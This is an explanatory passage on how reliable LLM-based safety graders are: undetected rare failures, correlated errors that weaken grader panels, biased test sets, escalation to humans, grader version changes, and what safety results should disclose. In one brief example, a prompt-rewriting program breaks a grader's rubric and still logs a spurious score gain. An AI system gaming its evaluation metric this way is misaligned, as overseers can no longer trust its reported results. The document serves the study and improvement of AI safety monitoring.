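Correcting a grader's errors cannot make up for a sample that contains no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 outputs from a model typically contained no failures. Even with a perfect grader, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%, or 1,500 unsafe replies per million. If the grader misses failures, the true rate could be even higher. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in agents handling transactions. In one test it flagged nothing, which gave little indication of how many failures there were.

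*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes rare failures common enough to study by building a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then uses that version to estimate how often the original would produce harmful outputs. This could require far less sampling, but a grader still has to recognise the harmful outputs. The grader's error rates may also differ between the two versions if they write differently.

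### Why a panel can be wrong together

A developer who can't correct one grader's errors might take a majority vote of several graders. If three graders each miss 10% of unsafe outputs and their mistakes are independent, the majority vote misses 2.8%. If they all miss the same outputs, the vote still misses 10%.

A common estimate of how many independent votes a panel is worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

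where n is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and adding any number of similar models could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, though independent graders of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together.

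Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the hundred people did not choose. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an even stronger correlation between errors with newer models and data closer to safety. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 compared 300 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety research dataset. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 68% of pairs, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%. Some of the labels could be wrong, in which case models that answered correctly would be counted as sharing an error.

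In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four safety graders were nearly unanimous about the outputs for several harmful requests, but consistently disagreed with people. Three of the graders were right on 51% to 59% of all outputs, but on only 17% to 30% of those that all the other graders got wrong. The two ranges would have been about the same if the graders' mistakes had been independent. Averaging the graders' scores didn't produce a clear relationship with human ratings either.

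Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had more success with a panel of three graders, which they chose partly for their opposite biases about answer order. Irrelevant features affected this panel less than they affected panels of larger or smaller models. But it agreed with people only 70% of the time, compared with 71% for the best single grader. Choosing graders with opposite biases can reduce a known bias, but it may not remove biases that nobody has identified.

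Panels of graders can also make weak evidence look strong. If ten graders judge 100 outputs, a researcher has 1,000 votes but still only 100 outputs. Hossain and colleagues found that treating votes as independent produced a statistically significant result in up to 28% of comparisons where a test that counted outputs found none. Researchers can easily avoid this mistake by counting outputs instead of votes.

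### Harder and easier test sets

*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers two collections, one of which, JudgeStressTest, contains 971 outputs on which at most one of the four graders matched the human label. It is a useful source of difficult cases for developing a new grader, but its scores are easy to misread. This selection limits the four original graders to an average of at most 25%, so a coin toss, at 50%, would appear to beat them. Choosing outputs where graders disagree with people also tends to collect any mistakes in the human labels, so a developer should have people relabel a sample before treating every disagreement as the new grader's error.

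ReliableBench keeps only the 41 harmful requests that the graders handled best. Attack success rates on these requests should contain less grading error, which helps when comparing attacks. But if graders do worst on subtle propaganda, the benchmark can't measure whether an attack produces it, because those requests have been removed. Its results therefore apply only to harms that are easier to grade.

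### Sending uncertain cases to people

Texas has human raters score the essays that its scoring program is least confident about, and safety teams can do the same with a grader's scores. Kohli mentions *Trust or Escalate*, a framework by Jung and colleagues that uses one model's confidence to decide when a person should review the case and provides statistical guarantees about the result.

Having people review a grader's uncertain verdicts works if most of its mistakes are among them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research finding that safety graders tend to be overconfident, especially about outputs from jailbreak attacks. Disagreement within a panel of graders doesn't reliably identify mistakes either. If Kohli had sent every item the panel disagreed on to human reviewers, the reviewers would have read 681 of the 1,000 items, and about 29 of the other 319 verdicts would still have been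 wrong. Ordinary outputs would probably cause less disagreement than Kohli's items, but people should still check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

### Giving the grader more information

Some errors come from the information the grader receives. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that found three passages about building costs and then answered that the passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor. A grader that received only the answer found nothing wrong with it. When the grader also received the passages, it detected that one of them gave a price range.

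Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested whether graders do better when given the source document, using 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a grader flags and the share of sound claims it passes, so guessing scores 50%. Three graders whose prices differed by at least a factor of ten scored 57% to 59% without the document and 78% to 80% with it. Supplying the document therefore helped far more than paying for a more expensive grader. In a separate test, supplying only the most relevant 11% of a source helped almost as much as supplying all of it.

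Other information can make a grader less accurate. When a grader checked news summaries against the original article, adding a correct summary written by a person cut its balanced accuracy from 77% to 62%. The grader began flagging true sentences, probably because the added summary left out those facts. On questions with only one right answer, supplying that answer helped.

None of these tests involved harmful content, but they support giving a safety grader the background it needs, such as the relevant guideline for medical advice. They also suggest that giving it an expert's list of essential steps is risky, because a list that covers only one method might lead the grader to reject another that works. Extra information also can't help with rules that a grader ignores, as many graders did when Alloula and colleagues changed the policy.

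### When the grader is replaced

Developers regularly replace graders with newer versions, which can change a chatbot's score even if the chatbot stays the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy.

| What changes | How to detect it | What to do |
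|---|---|---|
| The new grader is harsher or more lenient, but ranks texts in the same order | More than 10% of texts move across the pass mark | Recalibrate the scores |
| It ranks texts in a different order | The two versions' rankings differ more than repeated runs of either version | Rescore the old texts or keep the old grader |
| It barely distinguishes between texts | More than half get the same score, or good and flawed texts get similar scores | Withhold the new grader |

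Mistral Small 3.2 had the third problem, giving 93% of the proposals the same score even though its written comments were specific to each one. The main difference between Qwen 3.6 and Qwen 3.5 was that 3.6 was more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. But 37% of the proposals in the top 30% also changed, which is more than repeated runs of the same version would explain. Recalibration can correct Qwen 3.6's average score, but an adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order can't restore the old ranking.

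Zhang and Yang propose checking for these problems before switching to a new grader version, using about 200 calls to the graders on a fixed set of texts. They chose their thresholds after seeing some of the results, then applied them unchanged to two further replacements. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the check indicated that recalibration was needed. Recalibrating reduced disagreement about which proposals passed from 33% to 19% on a larger set.

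Testing organisations keep anchor essays with settled scores and have new raters or programs score them, so that a change in the scorers isn't mistaken for a change in the students. A safety team could keep a similar set of outputs with carefully checked human labels. It would need separate results for each type of harm, since Mistral's collapse on research proposals didn't occur when it reviewed code. It would also need to add outputs from new models and attacks, because a fixed set can reveal changes in the grader but can't show that it handles new material. If a developer has stored outputs from earlier safety tests, rescoring them with the new grader is the simplest way to make old and new results comparable.

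### What a safety result should disclose

Small details of grading can change a result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that tried to improve a grader by rewriting its instructions. The program replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the grader stopped giving readable ratings. The software counted each missing rating as 3 out of 5, which happened to be closer to the human average, so it recorded an improvement and kept the broken instructions.

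*SafeStart* (2026) gives enough detail to rule out that kind of mistake. It counts unreadable verdicts as safe and reports that only one of Llama Guard 3's 213,816 verdicts was unreadable. It also states that the HarmBench classifier received only the first 512 tokens of each answer, so any harm after that point couldn't affect the verdict.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) names the exact version of its grader and reports a human check of 185 responses. The annotator hadn't seen the grader's verdicts, and the kappa for unsafe answers was 0.86. The paper also discloses that the sample deliberately included extra unsafe responses. Without that detail, a reader might expect the same kappa on ordinary outputs, where unsafe answers are rarer.

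Fiedler recommends reporting the correction method, the labelled sample, the grader's error rates and what the confidence intervals cover. For a safety result, a reasonable minimum would be:

- the grader's exact version, instructions, policy and threshold, and the text it received, including any cut-off
- how the researchers counted unreadable verdicts, and how many replies they allowed per request
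- how they chose the outputs for human checking, who labelled them, and how often the labellers agreed with each other
- the number of correct and incorrect verdicts on safe and unsafe outputs, separately for each model and attack
- the raw and corrected rates, with an interval that includes uncertainty about the grader's errors
- whether anyone used the same grader to train the model or search for attacks.

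A developer could report most of this in a short paragraph. It might say that the grader flagged 6.7% of outputs, and that people judged 537 of 2,000 flagged outputs and 6 of 3,000 passed outputs to be unsafe. The estimated true rate of unsafe outputs would then be 2.0%, with a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 2.2%. Readers could redo the calculation, and anyone who doubted the labels could ask to see the 543 outputs that people had called unsafe.
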